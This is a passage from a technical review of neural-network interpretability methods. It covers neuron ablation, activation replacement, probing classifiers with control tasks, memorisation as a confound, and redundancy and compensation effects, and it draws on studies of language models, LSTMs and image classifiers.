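*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) extended the test across tasks to six much larger language models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. These models use a single stack of layers to read the text and predict what comes next, rather than a separate encoder and decoder. Their neurons are the units inside the feed-forward modules.

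The 46 tasks cover language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of similar inputs with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". Instead of training a mask, Han and colleagues scored each neuron by

$$(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}})\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

where $L$ measures the model's preference for the correct answer. A neuron scores high if its activation differs between the two inputs and a small change in it would affect the answer. This estimates the effect of replacing each neuron's activation without having to test every neuron separately.

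They selected the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. During a second task, they replaced those neurons' activations with the ones produced by that task's alternative input. To test whether addition neurons matter for grammar, for instance, they could run the model on "The actresses" but give those neurons their activations from "The actress". If the neurons carry information about grammatical number, the model should then prefer the wrong verb form.

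Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when both tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. The effects for neurons from each domain were:

| Domain of the neurons | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
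| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. The average of 25.9 also depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore about two thirds of the pairs within a domain. Many of these tasks are closely related, such as the same additions written in digits and in words. If all four domains counted equally, the average drop would be about 19 points.

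Han and colleagues repeated the experiment with zero and mean ablation on one model, Qwen2.5-32B. The contrast between domains remained, but accuracy fell much less than with replacement. Intervening on formal reasoning neurons lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.9 points with replacement, 8.0 with mean ablation and 6.2 with zero ablation. Replacement probably has the larger effect because it also supplies evidence for the wrong answer. Han and colleagues used the same neurons for each intervention, whereas Mondorf and colleagues trained a new mask for each constant and so obtained different neurons.

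The separation is also strongest in very small groups. In the same model, intervening on the top 5% of neurons lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points across domains, a ratio of 2.6, compared with 9.0 for the top 0.1%. The string-editing groups contain at least 13% of the neurons in a much smaller network, so they may include many neurons with general functions as well as a core of more specialized ones.

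The scores come from the last position before the answer, so some of the selected neurons may help produce a type of answer rather than work out which answer is correct. Arithmetic tasks have numbers as answers, and most of the grammar tasks require a choice between forms of a word. Han and colleagues showed that similarity between the prompts doesn't explain the overlap between tasks, but they did not check similarity between the answers. A useful experiment would compare two tasks that have the same kind of answer but different reasoning, such as adding numbers and predicting a program's numerical output, with two tasks that share the reasoning but require different kinds of answer.

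## How memorisation misleads the tests

Memorisation can mislead a search for functional groups in two ways. The network may have memorised a separate answer for each combination in its training data. Or the diagnostic classifier may memorise which label belongs to which training example, instead of detecting a property that the network represents. Either way, the classifier can be highly accurate even when the network has no functional group for the property.

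### A network with one unit per pair

The eight lookup tables form 64 ordered pairs. A network could have one hidden unit for each pair, where unit $u_{ij}$ is 1 if the input names table $i$ and then table $j$, and 0 otherwise. The active unit selects one of 64 stored lists, each containing the final answers for the eight bit strings. The network therefore stores 64 × 8 = 512 answers, although the eight tables have only 64 entries in total.

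A linear classifier can still read the second table perfectly by adding up the eight units for the pairs that end in it:

$$\text{score}(j) = \sum_{i=1}^{8} u_{ij}$$

For the input 001 t2 t3, only $u_{23}$ is active, so t3 scores 1 and every other table scores 0.

Ablation gives the same misleading result. Zeroing the eight units for t3 makes the network fail on the eight pairs that end in t3 and leaves the other 56 intact, while keeping only those units preserves the eight and destroys the 56. The group passes the tests for being decodable, necessary and sufficient, although nothing in the network applies t3 to an intermediate result. Any eight units would pass the same tests for the eight pairs they serve, even if those pairs had no table in common.

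A replacement experiment can reveal the problem, but only if the source run differs from the target run in its first table as well as its second. Suppose a researcher copies the units for pairs ending in t2 or t3 from a run on t1 t3 into a run on t1 t2. The network gives the answer for t1 t3, as if only the second table had changed. If the source is a run on t5 t3 instead, a reusable group for t3 should still produce the answer for t1 t3, but this network gives the answer for t5 t3 because $u_{53}$ is now the active unit.

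### Classifiers tested on held-out pairs

A researcher can also expose the problem by withholding some pairs from the classifier. The network has learned all 64 pairs, but the researcher trains the classifier on only 56. Each table comes second in exactly one of the remaining eight.

In the pair network, the units for the eight held-out pairs are 0 throughout the classifier's training. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the unit's activation, so the weights on these units keep their starting values. If those values are zero, the classifier gives the same answer for all eight held-out pairs and gets one of them right, an accuracy of 12.5%. Random starting weights give the same accuracy on average.

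By contrast, in a network with eight units for the first table and eight for the second, each second-table unit is active in seven of the 56 training pairs. The classifier therefore learns a useful weight for each of these units and also gets the held-out pairs right.

The same split works for ablation. The researcher selects the group for t3 using the 56 pairs, then ablates it and tests all 64:

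| Test | 64 pair units | 8 + 8 table units |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy on the 56 training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Classifier accuracy on the 8 held-out pairs | 12.5% | 100% |
| Ablating the t3 group breaks the 7 training pairs ending in t3 | Yes | Yes |
| Ablating the t3 group breaks the held-out pair ending in t3 | No | Yes |

In the Finnish study, a similar test would have selected the gradation units using words with p and t, then scaled them in words with k.

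A classifier's failure on held-out pairs is more informative than its success. It can succeed simply because the encoder has just received the table's name, which is probably why a classifier could identify the current table in the memorising baseline of the lookup-table study. Success shows that the information has the same form in different pairs, but only an intervention can show that the network uses it. Failure is not conclusive either, since a classifier may need more than 56 pairs to distinguish the second table from accidental features of the training pairs.

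Recent work on factual knowledge has also tested whether neurons are reusable. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) contrasts its method with an earlier one that located neurons for a single fact by rephrasing it. Neurons found that way could, like the pair units, serve only one combination of a person and an attribute. The 2026 study kept the person or other entity fixed and varied the attribute, then checked whether the selected neurons also responded to aliases, misspellings and names in other languages. It found compact groups of neurons in early layers for some entities but not for all.

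### Ablation curves for memorised labels

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether ablation can show how much a network has memorised. They trained image classifiers on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and the much larger ImageNet collection. For some networks, they shuffled the labels of a fraction of the training images, so that a cat might be labelled "truck". A network can learn these shuffled labels only by memorising them, because no rule predicts them.

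They then zeroed units in random order and plotted accuracy on the training images against the share of units removed. In the convolutional networks, a unit was a whole feature map, the output of one filter across the image. Accuracy fell faster in networks trained on shuffled labels, although shuffling a larger fraction of the labels didn't always make it fall faster. Adding random noise to all units produced a similar difference.

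Of 200 networks trained on true CIFAR-10 labels, the five that generalised best also withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. The networks had different learning rates, which may have influenced both generalisation and robustness.

Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a memorising network uses more of its capacity, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to matter. The pair network is a counterexample, because it memorises but withstands ablation better than the network with separate units for the two tables. If a researcher removes each unit with a probability of 25%, the pair network keeps 75% of its answers on average, because each answer depends on one unit. The other network keeps only 0.75² ≈ 56%, because each of its answers depends on two units. The pattern in the image classifiers therefore depends on how training distributes information, and a steep ablation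 curve doesn't prove memorisation.

Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, can hide memorisation from ablation tests. Morcos and colleagues pointed out that a memorising network could withstand dropout by copying its information to just enough units. In their experiments, networks trained on shuffled labels tolerated ablation up to about the fraction of units dropped in training, but their performance fell quickly beyond that point.

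They also tested whether units that respond mainly to one class are especially important. For each unit they calculated

$$\text{class selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean for all other classes. A unit with means of 0.9 and 0.1 has a class selectivity of 0.8.

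In the MNIST network, the correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Measuring each unit's information about all the classes, instead of its selectivity, gave similar results.

The low correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it is a reason not to assume that strongly responsive units are important, but the damage was measured over all classes. If a unit matters only for images of the digit 7, ablating it can affect only about a tenth of the MNIST test images. Selective units may therefore still be important for their own class, and testing that would require measuring accuracy for each class separately.

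In these networks, mean ablation did more damage than zero ablation, the opposite of what the earlier Transformer study found. This is likely because these units output zero whenever their input is negative, so the next layer often received zeros during training.

Morcos and colleagues used training and test images from the same distribution, and left open whether their results would hold for a stricter kind of generalisation. One such kind is generalisation to held-out compositions, which are new combinations of familiar parts.

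### Control tasks for the classifier

A linear classifier can fit labels that have nothing to do with the network's computation. With 512 units, it can fit any yes-or-no labelling of 513 hidden states unless the states all lie on one hyperplane. The lookup-table training set has only 168 examples with two tables, so perfect accuracy on their final encoder states would be weak evidence that the labels reflect the network's computation. Testing on new sentences helps, but those sentences reuse words from training. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a classifier can learn that "walk" is a verb without detecting its role in the sentence.

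*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the control task that Antverg and Belinkov later used to check for memorised words. For parts of speech, each word gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it in every sentence, so "walk" might be tagged as a preposition everywhere. The classifier can't predict the random tags of words that weren't in its training data, except by chance. The classifier's selectivity is its accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random ones, which is a different measure from the class selectivity of a unit.

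They used word vectors from the first layer of ELMo, an LSTM language model that gives a word different vectors in different sentences. These are the results in percent:

| Classifier | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

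(A rank-10 classifier first reduces the word vector to ten weighted sums.)

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear classifier improved accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and 21.6 points on random tags. The small gain on real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech non-linearly. Even the linear classifier memorised most of the random tags, so using a linear classifier only partly prevents memorisation. Smaller hidden layers, fewer training sentences and a penalty on large weights could improve selectivity. Dropout, the most popular remedy, generally did not help the classifiers with hidden layers on this task.

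The more powerful classifier also tended to label "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the correct tag is singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and combined them. If so, the classifier created the distinction itself rather than finding it in ELMo.

Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear classifier was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from word identity, which is easier to decode from that layer.

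Random labels for individual symbols would be a poor control for lookup tables. The real label is the table's name, so giving each name a random label mostly renames the classes, and the classifier can learn the new names as easily as the old ones. Selectivity would be close to zero even for a network that composes perfectly.

Assigning a random label to each *pair* is more useful. In the pair network, a linear classifier can fit any such assignment, so its selectivity is zero. It can't fit every assignment when the two tables have separate units. Suppose t1 t1 and t2 t2 have label A, while t1 t2 and t2 t1 have label B. The classifier's score for A minus its score for B is the sum of a contribution from the first table and one from the second. This difference has the same total over the two A pairs as over the two B pairs, so it can't be positive for both A pairs and negative for both B pairs.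 Most random assignments of eight labels to 64 pairs contain at least one such pattern. The classifier may still fit many of the other labels, so held-out pairs distinguish the two networks more clearly.

### Objections to control tasks

Control tasks assume that a network's representations cannot contain information about random labels, so any success in predicting them must come from the classifier. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its own prompting-based probe scored 74.5% on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper argues that if success on random tags depended only on the probe, the probe should be able to learn them from any representation.

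In Hewitt and Liang's results, subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives a linear classifier's accuracy on random tags. That classifier scored 71.2% with ELMo's first layer, 65.2% with its second, and 75.7% with an untrained network that received ELMo's basic word vectors. Its score on random tags therefore depends on how clearly the vectors identify each word.

The objection that selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe mainly rules out treating it as a fixed property of the classifier. It is compatible with Hewitt and Liang's interpretation. They compare a probe to a craftsperson, whose results depend on materials as well as skill, and they use differences in selectivity to compare layers.

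A classifier that can memorise doesn't necessarily do so on the real task. The classifier with 1,000 hidden units might read parts of speech from ELMo in the intended way, even though it can learn random tags. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats low selectivity as inconclusive because it doesn't show whether the classifier used a shortcut.

Random tags for words also control for only one shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) had to deal with another, the position of a hidden state in a model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early positions, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position.

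The study used two controls. One gave all the states at a position the same random label, to measure how well a probe could do from position alone. The other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept the link between position and success but made differences between individual states uninformative. All 50 probes in the main results did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they must have used more than position. The average advantage was 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

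### Finding text that a model has memorised

Researchers can also use memorisation to test the search methods, if they know what a model has memorised and where. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, created such cases by adding new sentences to language models. They took 156 definitions of things that became widely known in 2021, after the models' training data had been collected. For each definition, they randomly chose a small share of the feed-forward neurons and trained only the weights leading out of them until the model had memorised the sentence.

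They compared five methods of finding these neurons. Hard Concrete and Slimming, both adapted from network pruning, learn a mask over all the neurons at once, much like the masks for string editing. The others use integrated gradients, the size of the activations, or the effect of zeroing one neuron at a time. All five did far better than random selection, and the pruning methods did best. When 0.1% of the neurons were altered, the top 0.5% ranked by Hard Concrete included more than 80% of them in three of the four models.

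That figure measures how many of the altered neurons a method finds, without penalising it for including others. A group of 0.5% of the neurons is five times as large as the correct one. If it contains 80% of the altered neurons, they make up only 16% of the group, and the other 84% were not altered. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may not use all the neurons they altered.

Their second benchmark uses text that the models had memorised during their original training, such as quotations and addresses. The correct neurons are unknown here, so the researchers zeroed the selected ones and measured how much of the target text the model could still reproduce. They also checked its memory of other texts. For Pythia-6.9B, zeroing 0.5% of the neurons in each layer reduced accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

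| Method | Target text | Other memorised texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activation size | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random neurons | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The methods that did the most damage to the target also did the most damage to other texts. For Hard Concrete, the damage was also less specific to the target when more neurons were zeroed. With 0.1% of the neurons zeroed, the drop was 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 on other texts, a ratio of nearly eight to one. At 0.5%, the ratio was about four to one.

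In GPT2-XL, removing the neurons for one memorised address also damaged recall of other addresses, and there was similar overlap among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues suggest that Hard Concrete may have selected neurons that aren't specific to the target, or that the model may use the same neurons for related texts.

*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) makes the second explanation more plausible. It ablated attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention module, and found that the heads important for memorised text were largely shared within a domain, and that a small set mattered across domains. Chang and colleagues had examined only feed-forward neurons.

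Checking search methods against each other wouldn't show whether they are correct. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for methods that remove knowledge from models, explains that such a comparison is circular because treating one method's selection as the correct answer measures only agreement with that method. The votes among ranking methods in Fan and colleagues' study have the same limitation. *LACUNA* instead provides independent information about where a model encodes the knowledge.

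### Random strings and ordinary text

Planted memories may be easier to find than natural ones. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small language models on 20,000 children's stories that appeared once and 100 that were each repeated 128 times. In a second setting, the repeated stories had random strings of tokens attached.

Ghosal and colleagues tried to remove the memorised material by zeroing neurons that pruning or integrated gradients had identified. Integrated gradients worked very well for the random strings but less well for the ordinary stories. With both methods, removing the ordinary stories harmed the model's general performance more than removing the random strings did. They conclude that the model memorises natural text partly with the mechanisms it uses for language in general.

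The results of Morcos and colleagues on shuffled labels carry over only partly to ordinary text. A shuffled label resembles a random string, because nothing else the network has learned helps to predict it. A repeated story follows the same grammar as other stories, so a network can memorise it using what it has already learned. Its memorised answers and its general abilities may then share many units.

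*Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) concludes instead that memorisation and generalisation have separable neurons. But it induced memorisation by training models on fixed input-output pairs, and it acknowledges that its definition of generalisation is less complete. The disagreement may therefore come partly from the kind of material memorised.

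Ghosal and colleagues also tried to separate the two during training. They first allowed repeated stories to change only one set of neurons and all other text to change only the rest. They then knew where the memorised stories should be, but removing those neurons still harmed general performance because the remaining neurons had adapted to their presence.

Their alternative trains the shared neurons on all text and gives each repeated story an additional set of neurons that is active only for that story. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing these sets closed more than half of the gap between performance on repeated and unseen stories. General performance matched that of ordinary training. The remaining gap suggests that the shared neurons still held some of the memorised text.

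Standard training provides no such separation, and different methods can locate the same memory in different places. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) studied image generators in *Finding Dori* and found that two pruning methods selected inconsistent sets of weights for the same memorised image.

Even the list of memorised texts can be uncertain. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) sampled passages that an earlier study had listed as memorised by Pythia models. A passage counts as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduces the next 32 exactly. In their own runs, 10 to 20% of the passages failed this test. Only a small fraction of the tokens differed, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers. An ablation study that uses the same all-or-nothing criterion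 could count a passage as erased when a single token has changed, so the share of tokens reproduced is a safer measure.

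## How redundancy and unspecific damage mislead ablation

Even in a network that has memorised nothing, ablation can make important units look dispensable because other units carry the same information. It can also make a group look essential to a sub-function it has no part in, when removing the group disrupts the whole network.

Consider a network with two hidden units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, that has to copy one input bit. Both units hold the bit itself, 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 0.5. If 0 and 1 are equally common, the results are:

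| Intervention | Sum for bit 0 | Sum for bit 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| Zero one unit | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Zero both units | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Set one unit to its mean | 0.5 | 1.5 | 100% |
| Set both units to their means | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Give one unit its value for the opposite bit | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Either unit is sufficient on its own, so the network loses the bit only when both are zeroed. Someone who zeroes one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that the network stores the bit elsewhere. In the three-unit network of the first section, zeroing could identify the unit the decoder used because the decoder read only one of the two identical units, whereas here the network reads both. Such redundancy could explain why scaling five units hardly affected gradation in the Finnish model 8, although scaling irrelevant units would give the same result.

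The last row shows that replacement can expose a unit that zeroing misses. It does so by making the two copies disagree, which never happens on a real input.

### Too many groups to test

The obvious remedy is to ablate units in combination. However, a layer of 512 units, the size of the lookup-table encoders, has

$$\binom{512}{2} = 130{,}816 \text{ pairs} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \binom{512}{3} = 22{,}238{,}720 \text{ triples.}$$

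Testing all the pairs isn't enough either, because with a third copy of the bit, every pair would look dispensable. Testing all the triples would take more than eight months at one second per test.

A common shortcut is to rank the units by the damage caused by ablating each one alone, then ablate them together from the top of the list. This would fail in the two-unit network because ablating either unit alone does no damage, so both would rank below any unit whose removal causes even one more wrong answer.

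### Number units in language models

Two studies of grammatical agreement show how single and joint ablation work in LSTM language models. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, examined an English model with two layers of 650 units. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the model has to match the verb to "boys" and ignore "car". An answer was correct if the model gave "greet" a higher probability than "greets". They zeroed each of the 1,300 units in turn, and two stood out (a dash marks a drop of less than 10 percentage points):

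| Words before the verb | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| the boys | 100% | – | – |
| the boy | 100% | – | – |

Unit 776 carries the number of a plural subject across a noun that comes between the subject and its verb, and unit 988 does the same for a singular subject. Ablating either unit has little effect on "the boy greets", because other units hold the number of the most recent noun, so a researcher who tested only short sentences like this one would have missed both.

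Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of these short-range units. No single-unit ablation impaired performance on the simplest sentences, but zeroing all ten together did, and by significantly more than zeroing random groups of ten. Ablating units one at a time therefore missed their importance as a group. Lakretz and colleagues report that the drop was significant, but not how large it was.

The second study, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020), applied the ranking shortcut to 20 Italian LSTMs that differed only in their initial weights. It ranked each model's 1,300 units by the damage from ablating each one alone, then zeroed the top unit, the top two, and so on up to ten. When a singular noun followed a plural subject, average accuracy fell to chance after two units were zeroed, and every model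 reached chance with fewer than four. For gender agreement, when the intervening noun had the other gender, zeroing three units reduced average accuracy to 56% for masculine subjects and 52% for feminine ones.

Removing still more number units lowered accuracy on plural subjects to below 50%. The models were choosing the singular verb for most plural subjects, so Lakretz and colleagues concluded that singular is the default. A default can also hide damage, because a model that has lost all information about number and always chooses the singular is still right whenever the subject is singular. High accuracy on singular subjects after an ablation therefore doesn't show that the model still has information about number.

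The ranking worked for these models because ablating any one of their most important units did a lot of damage. If ablating the top units had changed little, mutually redundant units could still have been near the bottom of the list.

### Joint effects larger than the sum

In a very small layer, researchers can test pairs of units directly. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) did this for a classifier of handwritten digits whose first hidden layer has 20 units, and therefore 190 pairs. Removing both units of one pair made the network misclassify more than half of the sixes, but it classified those same images correctly when either unit was present.

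Zeroing two units together could also raise accuracy by more than the sum of their separate gains. Zeroing unit 5 raised accuracy on fives by 3.14 percentage points and zeroing unit 10 raised it by 0.45, but zeroing both raised it by 5.16. The same ablation made the network worse at some other digits.

Meyes and colleagues take it as a sign of redundancy when removing two units together does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. However, accuracy can show this pattern even if the two units carry different information. Suppose the network recognises a seven with a margin of 3 over the next-best digit, and two units each contribute 2 to this margin, one by detecting the top bar and the other by detecting the slanted stroke. Removing just one unit leaves a margin of 1, so the answer is still right, but removing both leaves a margin of −1, so the answer is wrong.

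Comparing the units' activations can distinguish copies from units that detect separate evidence. Copies should respond to the same images, whereas a detector for the bar and one for the stroke should differ on digits that have only one of these features.

### Copies and compensation

The copies in the two-unit network exist before anyone ablates anything. A network can also compensate only after the damage. Suppose that $h_2$ is in a later layer than $h_1$, that the bit $b$ also reaches it by another route, and that

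$$h_2 = \max(0,\; b - h_1)$$

In the intact network $h_1 = b$, so $h_2$ is always 0 and a diagnostic classifier finds nothing in it. If a researcher zeroes $h_1$, then $h_2$ becomes $b$ and the output stays correct. The usual ablations can't distinguish this backup from a copy:

| Test | Two copies | Unit with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy from $h_2$ | 100% | 50% |
| Output accuracy, $h_1$ zeroed | 100% | 100% |
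| Output accuracy, $h_2$ zeroed | 100% | 100% |
| Output accuracy, both zeroed | 50% | 50% |
| Output accuracy, $h_1$ zeroed and $h_2$ held at its intact value | 100% | 50% |

Holding $h_2$ at its intact value prevents it from responding to the loss of $h_1$, so the ablation measures only the direct effect of $h_1$ on the output. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which includes the responses of all later units.

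In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the direct and total effects of attention layers in a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompts required a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. To measure a layer's direct effect, they passed its output through the model's final output step and read off its contribution to the top answer's logit (the score before conversion to a probability). To measure the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and recorded how much the final logit changed.

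For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than in the intact model, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some later feed-forward modules, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less. Both changes offset part of the drop in that logit. The researchers called the compensation by later attention layers the Hydra effect, and noted that ablation still reduced the logit on average.

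Dropout can't explain this, because the model was trained without it. It is unclear whether layer 20 restores only layer 18's contribution to the output or also the information that later layers would have received from layer 18. McGrath and colleagues say that finding out would require ablating several layers together.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) that neighbouring layers respond to each other even in undamaged models, with each layer on average partly reversing what the previous one added. They compared the vectors that successive layers add to the model's shared vector, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Over about 100,000 tokens, the average for neighbouring layers was roughly −0.2. The pattern appeared in five of seven model families,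 including Llama 3 and Gemma, but not in GPT-2 or Phi.

To test whether the second layer was reacting to the first, they multiplied the first layer's contribution by factors from 0 to 2 before the second layer received it. The reversal grew stronger as the factor increased. At 0, which removes the contribution, the similarity became positive, most strongly in the earlier layers, meaning that the second layer now added some of what was missing.

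The study also suggests how an ablation can have little effect when nothing is redundant. Suppose the second layer responds to a small change $\Delta$ along some direction by adding $\lambda\Delta$. The total change after both layers is then

$$\Delta + \lambda\Delta = (1 + \lambda)\Delta$$

At $\lambda = -1$, the next layer completely erases what the previous layer wrote along a direction. Patrawala and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ for the 50 strongest directions in a layer's contribution, in cases where the next layer opposed that contribution. The values clustered around −1 and 0.5. Ablating a direction with $\lambda$ near −1 leaves almost no trace after the next layer, because that layer would have erased the information anyway, though it may have used the information first.

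These experiments measured how the next layer responded, not whether the model's answer stayed the same, and they tested whole layers rather than groups of neurons. Patrawala and colleagues also caution that removing a contribution entirely puts the model in states that don't arise in training or normal use, and that the compensation may have a different cause from the ordinary reversal.

### States the network never meets

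Any ablation can put the hidden units in a state that no real input produces. Suppose that one unit is 1 for questions and 0 for statements, and a second unit is 1 for statements and 0 for questions. On every real input, exactly one of them is active. Zeroing both gives the decoder a state that marks the sentence as neither a question nor a statement. If questions and statements are equally common, mean ablation sets both units to 0.5, which also never occurs on real input.

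The decoder may then stop early or output nonsense. A researcher studying how the network counts words could mistake the two units for counting neurons.

Replacing the units' activations with real ones reduces the problem only if both activations come from the same input. If each comes from a different random input, half the resulting pairs are impossible because both units are active or neither is. Activations from the same input always form a possible pair, but they can still conflict with the rest of the state, which might contain the word order of a question while the pair signals a statement.

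Replacement also adds noise, because the result depends on which input supplies the values. McGrath and colleagues took replacement values from 15 other prompts for each ablation. The ablated layer's direct contribution averaged close to zero across these prompts, as intended, but it varied considerably from one prompt to another, so a single replacement could have given a misleading result.

No replacement value for ablated neurons is reliable in every network. In the string-editing study, zero and mean ablation led to different groups of neurons. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by repeating an experiment with several kinds of replacement values and adding controls that measure how much of the damage is specific.

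### Random groups of equal size

The simplest control is to ablate random groups of the same size. Lakretz and colleagues used 1,000 random groups for each comparison in their English model. Apart from the short-range number units, they tested a group of "syntax units", selected for their large weights in a regression that predicted how deeply each word is nested in the sentence. Ablating the syntax units damaged agreement more than ablating random groups did, with p below 0.001 for sentences like "the boy near the cars greets" and 0.052 for those like "the boys near the car greet". If p is the share of random groups that did at least as much damage, about 52 of the 1,000 did so on the second type of sentence.

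This control shows whether the damage exceeds what any group of that size would cause, but not whether it is specific to the sub-function. Random units with similar activations would make a stricter comparison, as with the Finnish gradation units.

Ablating random groups also reveals little about redundancy. If two units in a layer of 512 are copies of each other, a random group of ten contains both about once in 2,900 draws. The random ablations will therefore look harmless even if the network depends heavily on the pair.

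### A control within the same input

A more specific control compares two parts of the network's output on the same input, one that the ablation should disrupt and one that it should leave intact. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) used this control in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, on an eight-layer Transformer that solves Sudoku by writing one digit placement at a time. In the last feed-forward module, they found 91 neurons that each activate when a particular empty cell has only one possible digit left. Each of the 81 cells has one or two such neurons.

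They chose 1,000 boards on which two cells each had a single possible digit. On each board, they took the cell the model was about to fill and set the neuron or neurons for that cell to their mean activation. The logit of the correct placement in that cell fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59. The logit of the correct placement in the other cell rose by 0.66.

General damage to the network should have lowered both logits. Both figures also come from the same run, so a difficult board or an unusual state can't explain the contrast.

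The drop of 11.4 alone does not show whether the neurons help select which cell to fill next or which digit to put in it. Before the last feed-forward module, the model already ranked the correct digit first among the nine for the cell in 98.8% of cases. The neurons then raised the logits of all nine digits for their cell by almost the same amount. The neurons therefore help select the cell rather than the digit.

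The lookup-table models would allow a similar control. For the input 001 t2 t1, ablating a group that applies t1 should change only the last output string, leaving the copied string and the result of t2 correct. But general damage can also accumulate in a recurrent network and affect the last output most, so the researcher should repeat the test with t1 first, giving the decoder the correct intermediate string before it applies t2. If only t1's result is wrong in both orders, accumulated damage is an unlikely explanation.

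### Ablating groups that a probe can read

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, reviewed earlier attempts to ablate units selected by linear probes and found inconsistent results. Removing the units most selective for a class or property impaired the network in some studies but had little effect in others, including one that removed a neuron that responded strongly to the sentiment of a text.

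They looked for an explanation in four image classifiers, including AlexNet and ResNet101. For each image class, they divided every layer's units into 16 equal-sized groups based on each unit's average activation over all images and its selectivity, the difference between its average activation for that class and for other classes. They trained a probe on each group, then zeroed the group and measured how far the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

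Probe accuracy was highest for the groups that responded either much more or much less to the class than to others. Ablation did the most damage in the group that was both the most selective for the class and the most active. Zeroing the units that responded much less to the class had no effect on recognising it, even though a probe could identify the class from them.

Part of this difference comes from the type of ablation. A unit that responds much less to juncos, a kind of bird, may already be near zero on pictures of them, so zeroing it changes almost nothing. The unit might still help the network rule out juncos when the picture shows something else, but Hayne and colleagues measured the damage only on images of the chosen class. Testing for this role would require images of other classes, or a replacement value that makes the unit active on a picture of a junco.

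The study is still good evidence that probe accuracy poorly predicts the result of zeroing a group. It is uncertain how far this finding applies to sequence-to-sequence models, because all four networks classify single images. Hayne and colleagues also ablated only one of the 16 groups at a time, so if two groups carried the same information, one could have compensated for the loss of the other.

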